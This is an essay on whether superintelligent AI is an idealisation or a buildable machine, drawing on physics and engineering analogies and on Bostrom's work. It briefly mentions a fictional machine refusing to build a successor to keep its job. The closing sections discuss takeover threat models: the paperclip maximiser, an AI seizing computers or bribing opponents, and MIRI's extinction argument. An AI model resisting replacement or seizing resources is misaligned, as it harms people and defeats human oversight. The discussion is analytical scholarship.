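# Superintelligent AI: idealised thought experiment or something that can be built

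## What superintelligence means and the two ways of reading it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds people in almost all domains of interest. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have reasoned about such machines for more than sixty years, and much of the discussion goes back to a monograph by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", on condition that it is obedient enough to explain how people can control it.

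One way to read that sentence, the idealised reading, is as an argument from a definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity can design better machines than anyone else can, and people no longer need to invent anything. The argument does not depend on what the machine is made of or when it arrives, just as a physicist can calculate how a block slides down a frictionless plane without having such a plane. Good assumes the machine's abilities, which isolates the question of what happens to human invention once people are no longer the best inventors.

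Good also meant a machine that engineers could build. He suggested linking its artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. On this reading, the sentence describes a future event, and facts about hardware, money and time bear on it. The century ended without such a machine, so the forecast was wrong, but this doesn't affect his reasoning about inventors, which didn't include a date.

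### Human-level, superhuman and maximal AI

Some of the disagreement about superintelligence is about words. Writers often use "AGI", "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) points out, but the terms refer to machines of very different ability.

Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI roughly as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed exact threshold. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces the disagreement to conflicting values, since anyone defining AGI has to decide which abilities are worth counting. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work and sets the bar above parity. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compares the machine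 with a well-educated adult. Morris and colleagues devised a scale, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), on which a "competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. Someone who writes programs better than half the population may still write them worse than most programmers, so one system could pass some of these tests and fail others.

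The usual source for the definition of superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes the definition in his 2014 book, which covers any intellect that performs far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest", however it works and whether or not it is conscious. Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), required the machine to be much smarter than the best human brains in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than one person at many tasks; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

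*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, describes how AI might develop from the human level to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Its fourteen authors include Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory, and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who has worked on the mathematics of ideal agents for over two decades. The report places AGI at roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. It sets a higher standard for superintelligence than Bostrom did, because an ASI must outdo large groups of experts rather than individuals. The report's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat this group, whose work adds up to several hundred thousand years of expert labour, and would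 take perhaps a year or less.

The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with better tools can do more, so a bar based on human performance otherwise rises as technology improves. In the extreme case, a group of people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Experts with 2010 technology and only ten years to work cannot do that. Genewein and colleagues also considered counting an AI as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes no difference to the results. They decided against this test, partly because it sets an even higher bar and partly because it could lead readers to think people would have no role left, when someone must still direct the machine towards results that people find worthwhile.

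AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any person, does not meet their standard for superintelligence because it is superior in only one domain. A system that performed at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would fall somewhere between AGI and ASI. They expect the first human-level AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already surpass people in many respects while falling short in others.

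A maximally capable AI, by contrast, is one that no AI could outperform on some stated measure. How capable it must be depends on the measure. A careful child already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could only equal the child at that game. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of a maximally capable agent, which no computer can run exactly. On this picture, human-level AGI, superintelligence and AIXI lie on one continuum, with AIXI at the end, which a real machine could approach but never reach.

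Because the three lie on one line, it is easy to slide from one to another in the middle of an argument. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the computer scientist Yann LeCun, rejects most definitions of AGI. In doing so, it extends an objection to something near the maximum to human-level AGI. It calls a definition "not feasible" if its scope is literally anything computable, because a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, none for each. This is a fair objection to any demand for strong performance at every computable task. But the paper also rejects as not feasible a definition from Morris and colleagues that requires only a wide range of tasks at or above the human level. A wide range is still finite, so the energy argument doesn't apply.

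Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", the news site The Decoder reported. Universal intelligence here means the ability to act well in all computable environments. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they aren't confusing the two, because people have neither. With finite memory, time and attention, a person can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. That is a good reason to dislike the word "general", but it doesn't cast doubt on whether a machine could match people at what people do, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't seem to doubt that either. They recommend replacing AGI as the goal with a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do and can also handle tasks that humans can't, which is much closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

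An argument can also slide upwards, from human-level AGI to superintelligence. It needs a premise to connect the two, and Good supplied one when he wrote that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, then "fairly probably" they could make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. This is an empirical claim and may be false. People sometimes go further and treat a superintelligence as all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues reject this, writing that even an AI far beyond the human level would not be certain to cure ageing or restore the climate.

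### Four senses of "feasible"

The word "feasible" causes similar trouble, because it has at least four senses.

In its weakest sense, "possible" means only that a description contains no contradiction. The logician Alasdair Urquhart gave the example of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, that succeeds at the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Such a program exists in the way that numbers exist. Whether anyone could build a device to run it depends on how much time and memory it would need. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann quotes the example in *If and Then* (2007), a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, and complains that writers on future technology likewise fail to separate what the laws of nature permit from what people can build.

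In a stronger sense, something is feasible if the laws of nature permit it. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a given volume with a given amount of energy can hold. A memory chip a million times denser than today's that stayed within this limit would break no known law, but it does not follow that anyone could make one. Bostrom concluded in 1998 that studies of physical feasibility show at best what will happen if people want it to, and that they cannot show when.

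A still stronger claim is that some course of engineering would lead to the machine, whether or not anyone now knows what that course is. Good made this kind of claim about the brain, suggesting that engineers might be able to simulate all its neurons for a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. Neither the money nor the components were available in the 1960s, but Good's point was that only money and work stood in the way.

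The most demanding sense is that present methods are enough, which LeCun denies. At Davos in January, according to Fortune (2026), LeCun said that neither training large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, nor training on text alone would ever lead to human-level intelligence. This is an objection to the method rather than to the possibility of human-level AI. LeCun has started a company to develop a different approach, models that learn from video to predict the consequences of actions, and calls it the next revolution in AI.

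If superintelligence is possible in a stronger sense, it is also possible in every weaker sense, since anything present methods can produce must be physically possible. It follows that if superintelligence is impossible in a weaker sense, it is impossible in every stronger one. A contradiction in the idea would therefore rule out building it by any method, whereas the failure of language models would rule out only language models. AIXI is logically consistent, but running it exactly is impossible in every stronger sense. This does not show whether superintelligence is possible, because a superintelligence is a finite machine that need not be the best possible.

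### Conditional arguments

Many arguments about superintelligence are conditional. They have the form "if such an AI existed, this would follow", so someone can make one without claiming that such an AI will exist.

A critic therefore cannot refute a conditional argument by saying that the machine will never exist. The critic has to suppose that it does exist and show that the predicted consequence might still not follow. Good discussed one such objection, from a science-fiction story in which a machine that could design a better one refuses to because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Neither argument depends on whether anyone will build such a machine.

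The objection that superintelligence will never exist can make an argument pointless, depending on the argument's purpose. If the aim is to advise a government, a warning about a machine that no one will ever build gives the government nothing to act on. Nordmann adds that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and speculation draws it away from technologies already in use. If the machine is unlikely rather than impossible, a small chance of a very large harm can justify preparation, but the adviser then needs some estimate of that chance and has moved to the buildable reading.

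If the aim is instead to find out whether two ideas are connected, for instance whether great intelligence must bring good intentions, it does not matter whether the machine is ever built. Its description only has to be free of contradictions, because a contradiction could be used to prove anything.

Nordmann mainly criticises people who start with an "if" and later treat it as fact. Nordmann accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But some advocates of life extension go on to say that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder. They now treat the supposition as fact, without having offered any evidence for it. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening" the conditional. Writers can do the same with superintelligence when they show what such a machine would do and then proceed as if it were coming.

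A text can legitimately use both readings if the writer supplies what each one requires. Genewein and colleagues do so openly, approaching superintelligence "from below" by extrapolating from existing systems and trends, and bounding it from above with AIXI, a machine nobody can build. It is therefore more useful to ask which reading each conclusion requires, and whether the evidence supports it on that reading, than to ask whether the whole text is a thought experiment or a forecast.

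*The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, makes two separate claims. It argues that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like present understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI also says it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. A reader could accept the first claim but doubt the timing, perhaps for LeCun's reasons, or accept the timing but expect developers to learn to control what they build. MIRI's call for governments to halt development in the near term rests on both claims, which need separate evidence.

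## Idealisations in physics and engineering

The idealised reading treats a superintelligence much like a frictionless plane, which physicists use to predict how real objects slide while knowing roughly when the prediction will fail. An idealisation in this sense is a separate system, real or imagined, some of whose properties inexactly describe the system under study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists both frictionless planes and omniscient, fully rational agents as standard examples. That doesn't make them equally trustworthy, and the history of the frictionless plane shows how trust in an idealisation can be justified.

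### Galileo's plane

In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo assumed that a ball on a slope gains equal amounts of speed in equal times. The distance it travels therefore grows as the square of the time, so the ball goes four times as far in twice the time. He also assumed that the ball's final speed depends only on the height of the slope. A speaker in the book's dialogue accepts this on condition that the plane is hard and smooth, the ball is perfectly round and nothing else resists the motion.

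Galileo knew that mathematics alone could not show that real balls behave this way, since "anyone may invent an arbitrary type of motion" and deduce its properties. He therefore cut a straight groove in a board twelve cubits long, lined it with smooth parchment, tilted the board and rolled a bronze ball down it. He timed the ball by weighing the water that ran out of a vessel during the descent. The ball covered a quarter of the groove in half the time it took to cover the whole, and across a hundred trials the distance was proportional to the square of the time at every slope he tried.

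A block sliding down a slope of angle θ accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where g is the acceleration of free fall, 9.81 metres per second squared, and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is close to zero for very slippery surfaces. The frictionless ideal sets μ to exactly zero. At 30° with μ = 0.05, it gives 4.91 metres per second squared instead of 4.48, an overestimate of about 9.5%. If μ is above tan 30°, or about 0.58, the error is qualitative, because the ideal predicts that a block at rest will slide when friction actually holds it in place by matching gravity's pull along the slope.

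Whether friction is small enough to ignore also depends on the slope. With the same μ of 0.05 on a 5° slope, the acceleration calculated without friction is more than twice the true value, and below about 3° friction keeps the block from sliding at all.

An idealised model can predict the wrong acceleration and still predict correctly that distance grows as the square of the time. While a block slides, friction reduces its acceleration by a constant amount, so the square law still holds. It also holds for Galileo's ball, which rolled instead of sliding, although rolling reduces a solid ball's acceleration on a flat slope by two-sevenths. Whether an idealisation can be trusted therefore depends on the particular conclusion drawn from it.

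*Unlocking Limits*, by the philosophers Nguyen and Frigg (2020), shows how to use the frictionless model of a block sliding down a slope without pretending that friction is absent. If the slope has angle θ and coefficient of friction μ, ignoring friction misplaces the block by ½gμt² cos θ after t seconds. To keep the error under one metre after five seconds at 30°, μ must be below about 0.009. Nguyen and Frigg read the model as a claim that the block's real position lies within some distance of the calculated one, which increases with friction. On this reading, the model is accurate even for a very rough slope but gives little information. Once μ exceeds tan θ, the range of permitted positions includes the starting point, so we can no longer determine from the model whether the block moves at all.

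Galileo had a similar attitude to air resistance. He admitted that it varied in too many ways to describe exactly. *Two New Sciences* proposes to prove theorems for the case without resistance and then apply them "with such limitations as experience will teach". He reported that balls of lead and oak, dropped from heights of up to 200 cubits, landed almost together, with a gap of less than a hundredth of the fall. He recognised that in a long enough fall the air stops any object from gaining more speed, so the square law fails there.

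Galileo did not always learn of his errors from experience. He reported that a pendulum swinging out to 80° keeps time with one swinging out to 5°, even over hundreds of swings, but the wider swing takes about 14% longer.

### Reasons to idealise

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg sorted idealisations by what scientists hope to gain from them. Galilean idealisation distorts a problem to make it solvable, for example by ignoring friction, and scientists should remove the distortion once better mathematics or faster computers allow it. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the causes that make a difference. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, ignores collisions between molecules, and including them would not change its predictions at low pressure. In multiple-models idealisation, no single model serves every purpose, so scientists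 use several that contradict one another. The US National Weather Service, for example, combines three incompatible models to get the most accurate forecasts.

Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, argue that some models fit none of these categories because they aren't meant to describe any real system. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists devised to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Hawks fight until they are injured or the rival retreats, while doves make threats and retreat if attacked. The winner gains a resource worth V, and an injured animal loses C, which is more than V. Two hawks get (V − C)/2 each on average, a hawk facing a dove gets V and the dove gets nothing, and two doves get V/2 each on average. The two strategies do equally well when hawks make up a fraction V/C of the population,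 so if C is five times V, one animal in five is a hawk.

At the time, biologists commonly explained restraint in fights by saying that natural selection favours whatever is good for the group. The game shows that selection acting on individuals could also produce restraint. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but Rohwer and Rice see no need to remove these assumptions, since the game is not about a particular species. They also reject the objection that the game is minimalist because it isolates a real cause, natural selection, since it does not identify what caused restraint in any actual population. For the same reason, the game shows only that restraint could evolve in this way, and it would take evidence about real animals to show that it did.

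### When the extreme case misleads

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealisations, which scientists often conflate. An approximation is an inexact description of the system itself, while an idealisation introduces a second system. For example, when an object falls through thin air, its speed after t seconds is gt minus some small corrections. Dropping the corrections gives an approximation, whereas likening the object to one falling in a vacuum, whose speed is exactly gt, gives an idealisation.

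Keeping the description and dropping the second system turns any idealisation into an approximation, but not every approximation can be turned into an idealisation. A colony of bacteria, for example, grows roughly exponentially. The exponential formula becomes more accurate as the colony gets larger, because the count must be a whole number and rounding matters less. But an infinite colony cannot serve as the ideal case, because doubling infinity gives infinity, so the formula no longer describes any growth.

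Norton, a philosopher of physics, uses three solids that grow without end to compare limit properties with limit systems. He tracks the ratio of each solid's surface area to its volume. The value this ratio approaches as the solid grows is the limit property, and whatever the solid itself approaches is the limit system.

One solid is a capsule, a cylinder of radius 1 and length a with a half-sphere at each end. Its ratio of surface area to volume is (2πa + 4π)/(πa + 4π/3), which is about 2.12 when a is 10 and 2.01 when a is 100, and approaches 2 as a increases. The capsule itself approaches an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is also 2, so the infinite cylinder is a good idealisation of a long capsule.

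A sphere of radius r has a surface-area-to-volume ratio of 3/r, which falls towards zero as the sphere grows. However, there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of zero, because every point on a sphere must be the same finite distance from its centre. Zero is the lower bound of the ratios of finite spheres. It can approximate the ratio of a very large sphere, but it is not an idealisation, because there is no second system with that ratio.

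The most misleading case is a sphere of radius 1 stretched in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid. Its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The ellipsoid, like the capsule, approaches an infinite cylinder, but the cylinder's ratio is 2. The ratios differ because an ellipsoid tapers along its whole length. As it gets longer, its middle looks more like a cylinder, but the taper moves outwards and never disappears. Using the infinite cylinder to estimate the ratio for a long ellipsoid would give a result about 15% too low, and making the ellipsoid longer would not remove the error.

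Nguyen and Frigg give the example of carpeting a staircase that rises one unit over a horizontal distance of one unit. As the steps become smaller and more numerous, the staircase looks more like a straight ramp, whose length is √2, or about 1.41. But the treads and risers always add up to 2, so a carpet cut to fit the ramp would be almost 30% too short.

Infinite systems in physics can be even worse guides to finite ones. Norton describes a row of masses joined by springs, a simple model of a crystal. Any finite row conserves energy, but an infinite row can start moving spontaneously, with no energy supplied, because a disturbance can arrive "from infinity". A physicist who relied on the infinite row to understand long finite rows would wrongly conclude that crystals can create energy.

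These cases suggest three questions to ask about any conclusion drawn from an extreme case:

- Is there a limit system, or only a limit property?
- Does the limit system have the property in question?
- Does the conclusion survive small departures from the ideal?

The answers depend on which property is in question. An iron magnet loses its magnetism when heated past a certain temperature. In the standard mathematical model, this change is perfectly abrupt only if the magnet has infinitely many atoms. Robert Batterman thinks the abruptness is what matters, so for him the infinite magnet differs in kind from every real one. Jeremy Butterfield looks instead at the strength of the magnetism, which gets closer to that of the infinite magnet as the number of atoms grows. Nguyen and Frigg describe the dispute without settling it, but either way the infinite magnet is a better guide to how strong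 the magnetism is than to how sharply it disappears.

Small departures from the ideal matter for a similar reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a condition from the philosopher Ronald Laymon: the closer a system comes to the ideal, the closer its behaviour must come to the ideal behaviour. Galileo's level plane satisfies this for some conclusions and not for others. An object sliding on a level plane without friction keeps the same speed forever, but any friction, however small, eventually stops it. With a friction coefficient of 0.001 and a starting speed of one metre per second, the object covers the first metre at almost constant speed, as the ideal predicts, but stops after about 51 metres.

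Coming close to an ideal does not always give a result close to the ideal one. Henri Poincaré found that when three bodies attract one another by gravity, two almost identical starting positions can lead to very different paths. An astronomer who measures the starting positions accurately can still predict the motion for a limited time.

### Putting back what the ideal left out

Scientists can test whether a conclusion depends on an idealisation by putting back some of what the idealisation omitted. Philosophers call this de-idealisation and usually trace the idea to Ernan McMullin's work in 1985. Several have since doubted that scientists can do it, or need to. Weisberg took it to require a return to a full description of the system. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan objected that scientists seldom start from such a description and then simplify it, so they cannot just reverse their steps.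 Angela Potochnik argued that scientists leave many idealisations unchecked and make little effort to remove them.

Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, agree that nobody has a full description of anything, but they deny that scientists need one. A less idealised model is enough. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, with R a constant. It treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions:

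(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant a reflects the attraction between molecules and b their size, and setting both to zero gives the ideal law. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, the pressures given by the two equations differ by about 0.4%. In half a litre, the ideal law gives a pressure about 25% higher than the van der Waals equation. The van der Waals equation is also an idealisation, since it treats molecules as featureless hard spheres, but it shows where the ideal law becomes unreliable.

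Scientists cannot always find a constant to adjust in this way. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularity inside, where the theory breaks down, was an artefact of that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities arise without that symmetry. They used a different definition of a singularity, so their result was not a limit of the older models. Luo and Chua argue that the two definitions are still close enough for the new result to support the old one.

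Luo and Chua also allow an idealisation to be supported by analogy with another field. Physicists can define the energy of gravitational waves clearly only in an idealised universe that is flat at infinity. Electromagnetic waves certainly carry energy, and gravitational waves obey similar equations. Luo and Chua require a physical likeness as well as similar equations, and they point out that both kinds of wave can heat a detector.

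Measurements can test an idealised model, just as a better model can. Newton's theory at first gave only half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns, which shook confidence in his law of gravity. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation a step further, and the result agreed with observation. Niels Bohr's model of the atom predicted a key constant of the hydrogen spectrum to three figures, but discrepancies elsewhere persisted through years of refinement, and physicists gave it up.

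Some of this evidence is weaker than Luo and Chua suggest. They cite a 1964 result in favour of the Ising model, a simplified grid of magnets that physicists also apply to gases. The model gave 5.2 for a quantity that experiments put at about 4.2, while older models gave 3. That is only a slight improvement, and the case for the model rests more on later results that agreed better with experiment.

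Their reply to the critics is still convincing on the main point, because the gas law shows that a partial check can be informative. But the check requires either a more realistic model or something to measure. If nobody has built the object, only the model is available, and its own assumptions need support.

### Four ideals and what became of them

Engineers sometimes pursue an ideal directly, and the results have varied widely.

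In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine can extract from heat. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives off waste heat at a lower temperature T₂ can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work, with both temperatures in kelvin. For steam at 600°C (873 K) and cooling water at 30°C (303 K), the limit is 1 − 303/873, or about 65%. The best steam power stations achieve a little under 50%. An engine could reach the limit only by running without friction and infinitely slowly, so that heat never flows across a temperature difference, but it would then deliver no power and be useless in practice. Carnot's ideal is therefore a bound that engineers can approach and use to judge how much an engine could still be improved.

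Claude Shannon's limit on communication turned out to be more like a target for engineers. In 1948 Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer, proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a rate below which a suitable code can make errors as rare as anyone likes and above which no code can. For a channel of bandwidth W with signal power S and noise power N, under standard assumptions about the noise, the capacity is W log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise can carry up to about 30,000 bits per second.

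Shannon proved that good codes exist without constructing a usable one. He showed that randomly chosen codes have a small average error, and concluded that at least one of them must be good. Decoding such a code by brute force means comparing the received signal with every possible message, and a 1,000-bit message has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Practical codes came close to capacity only in 1993, when Claude Berrou and colleagues introduced turbo codes, which needed less than 20% more signal power than the theoretical minimum. By 2001 researchers had simulated codes that needed only about 1% more. The capacity resembles Norton's growing sphere. Codes approach it as their blocks of data get longer, but an infinitely long code would be unusable because the receiver would wait forever for the block to finish.

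Zero electrical resistance looked like an idealisation, similar to frictionless motion, until 1911, when Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory in Leiden cooled mercury to about 4.2 kelvin and found that its resistance suddenly vanished. In later experiments with superconducting coils, currents decayed so slowly that physicists estimated they would last at least 100,000 years. By contrast, the resistance of an ordinary copper wire falls as it cools but levels off at a value that depends on the wire's impurities.

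Superconductors carry a steady current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, magnetic field and current, so engineers have reached the ideal within limits. Zero resistance came from a different physical state, which mercury enters when cooled, rather than from making copper purer and colder. Physicists could not explain that state until 1957. Someone who had extrapolated from copper would have judged zero resistance unattainable, which is true of copper but not of every material.

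A perpetual motion machine, by contrast, is ruled out by physical law. It would supply work endlessly, either from nothing, which violates the conservation of energy, or by drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature, which violates the second law of thermodynamics. An object that merely moves forever does not count. Galileo's object on a level frictionless plane would do so, and a current in a superconducting ring very nearly does, but neither supplies any work. Better engineering does not bring the machine closer. A flywheel with less friction spins for longer, and without friction it would spin forever, but it would never give back more energy than someone put in.

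An impossible machine can still be useful in an argument. In 1586 the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin imagined a loop of evenly spaced balls draped over a triangular wedge. If the loop began to slide, each ball would take the place of the next and the arrangement would look the same, so the loop would slide forever. Stevin considered this absurd and concluded that the balls on the two slopes must balance. From this he worked out how the pull along a slope depends on its steepness, a relationship that appears as sin θ in the formula for Galileo's plane. Carnot's proof used a similar argument, that an engine that beat his limit could drive an ideal engine in reverse and have work left over without drawing any net heat from the hot source.

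### What these cases can show about AI

The four cases show that an ideal may be a target, a bound or neither. Describing an AI in idealised terms therefore does not mean that it cannot be built. Zero resistance was an idealisation, and engineers now use it in the magnets of hospital scanners. Nor does it mean that engineers will get arbitrarily close to the ideal if they work for long enough. They did with Shannon's capacity, but centuries of work on perpetual motion produced no working machine.

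These cases cannot show which kind of idealisation superintelligence is, because different evidence settled each one: a proof for Carnot's limit, a proof and then working codes for Shannon's, a measurement for superconductivity, and the laws of thermodynamics for perpetual motion. Comparing superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine requires naming the law it would break, and comparing it to Shannon's capacity requires a proof that it is attainable. Shannon's proof came 45 years before a practical code nearly reached the limit. Without such a law or proof, either comparison rests only on formal similarity, which Luo and Chua consider insufficient in the case of gravitational waves.

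Even a proven bound may leave plenty of room for improvement, as Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines does for today's engines. A superintelligence need not be the best possible machine, so a bound would rule it out only if the bound were close to the human level. The three questions therefore have to be asked separately about each conclusion drawn from the idealised models of AI in philosophy, economics and mathematics.

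## Superintelligence in philosophical thought experiments

Philosophers use imaginary superintelligent machines to study what people value and to warn of danger. Only the warnings depend on whether anyone could build such a machine. Nick Bostrom has written well-known examples of both.

### Meaning in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. They eventually reach "technological maturity", which *New Book Summary*, a digest of the book, describes as control over nature close to the maximum possible. Human effort then serves no practical purpose, and people can reshape their own minds and bodies. Bostrom calls this a "solved world" and asks what would give life meaning in it.

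According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which machines do all the paid work, from "deep redundancy", in which they also make private effort pointless. Under shallow redundancy, people would still have to exercise to stay fit and study to learn a language, whereas under deep redundancy tiny robots would condition their muscles while they sleep and an AI would edit the language into their brains. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a machine could replace parents, who would then be "slightly harming" their children by raising them themselves.

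The central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At technological maturity, machines do every useful task at least as well as people do.
2. Human effort therefore makes no practical difference.
3. A meaningful life has to add something of value to the world.
4. Lives in a solved world therefore lack something that makes life meaningful.

Step 3 comes from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life is directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom accepts that the conclusion follows from Metz's theory but asks why producing value should be necessary. People in a solved world could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more time and keener senses for doing so. He also thinks intense pleasure, beauty and "artificial purpose" might make up for some missing meaning. People find artificial purpose in climbing Everest, for example, although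 nobody needs them to climb it.

The argument doesn't require that the machine can be built. Whether a meaningful life must produce value is a question about meaning, so the supposition in step 1 only has to be free of contradiction. It comes close to contradicting itself, because some tasks have to be done by a particular person. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, one source of meaning Bostrom considers is a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs you, personally, to do something. No machine can do it for you, however capable, because the friend wants you to do it. The same is true of a child's drawing for its parents. Bostrom allows for such exceptions, so the remaining dispute is over how much meaning they could provide.

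Other claims in the book do depend on a machine that can be built. Bostrom gives two reasons to care about the solved world, and one is that civilisation "looks to be approaching a critical juncture", with important choices to make about its future. This claim about the real future requires that some course of engineering will lead to technological maturity, or at least has a fair chance of doing so, and that the choices will arise soon. Cuthbertson describes the solved world as years or millennia away, and if it is millennia away, a reader today has little to decide.

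Bostrom's other reason is that the idea can serve as "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator", whose extreme conditions reveal "the elementary constituents of our values". Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom takes a playful dive into utopia* quotes this passage from the book's first lecture. In ordinary life, several values are mixed together. A doctor enjoys the work, earns a living and cures patients, and may not know which of these makes the job worthwhile. In a solved world, the patients would recover just as well without the doctor. If the job then seems pointless to us, we have learned that we valued being useful, not only the patients' health or the pleasure of the work.

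The comparison with an accelerator is weaker when it comes to measurement. Physicists have detectors, whose results can contradict their expectations, but the thought experiment relies only on the reader's reaction to a story. A review also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024) criticises Bostrom for trying to satisfy the values of present-day culture, which are mostly adaptations to recent conditions. The reviewer expects to feel very differently about purpose after living for millions of years. People who could redesign their own minds might change even faster. The reader's reaction is therefore evidence about what people value now, which is all the thought experiment was meant to measure, but it is poor evidence about how anyone would feel in a solved world.

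It is also unclear whether the conclusion holds in a slightly less extreme case. Suppose people remained better than machines at one useful task in a thousand. If a meaningful life requires only some real contribution, a few hours a year of that task might be enough, and the problem would largely disappear. But if meaning depends on how much a person contributes, the nearly solved world is almost as bad as the solved one. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never returns to his two reasons for asking the question, so readers must work out for themselves which of the book's conclusions matter outside the thought experiment.

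### The paperclip maximiser

In a simpler version of Bostrom's warning, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible becomes superintelligent and turns the whole Earth, including its people, into paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. The example illustrates what he later called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

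As a counterexample to the belief that great intelligence necessarily brings good intentions, the paperclip maximiser only has to be conceivable. But people usually tell the story as a warning, and Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the argument behind the warning:

- Premise 1: A superintelligent AI is "a realistic prospect", and people could not control it.
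- Premise 2: An AI could have any goal at all, however intelligent it was.
- Conclusion: A superintelligent AI would therefore put humanity's survival at risk.

This argument depends on superintelligence being a "realistic prospect", whereas *Deep Utopia*'s question about meaning does not. Without that premise, we can conclude at most that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if someone built one. Müller and Cannon add that so great a risk deserves discussion even if its probability is very small.

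Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, a mind like ours but more capable in every way, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective ways to reach any given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of its central term is invalid, so they test the argument using each meaning in both premises.

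If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon accept that the machine could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, but they doubt that it would threaten humanity's existence. AlphaGo poses no such threat because it considers nothing beyond the Go board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it could also win by bribing its opponent or seizing more computers. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to step back and reconsider the problem as a mark of general intelligence. They illustrate it with a general who may see that losing a battle is the way to win the war, whereas a foot soldier looks for the best way to carry out an order.

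If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon doubt the second premise. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reconsider that goal, so a machine that far exceeds people in virtually all domains should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo that works out that killing everyone would raise its chances of winning, but never that some things matter more than Go. They find it arbitrary that the machine could have the first thought but not the second.

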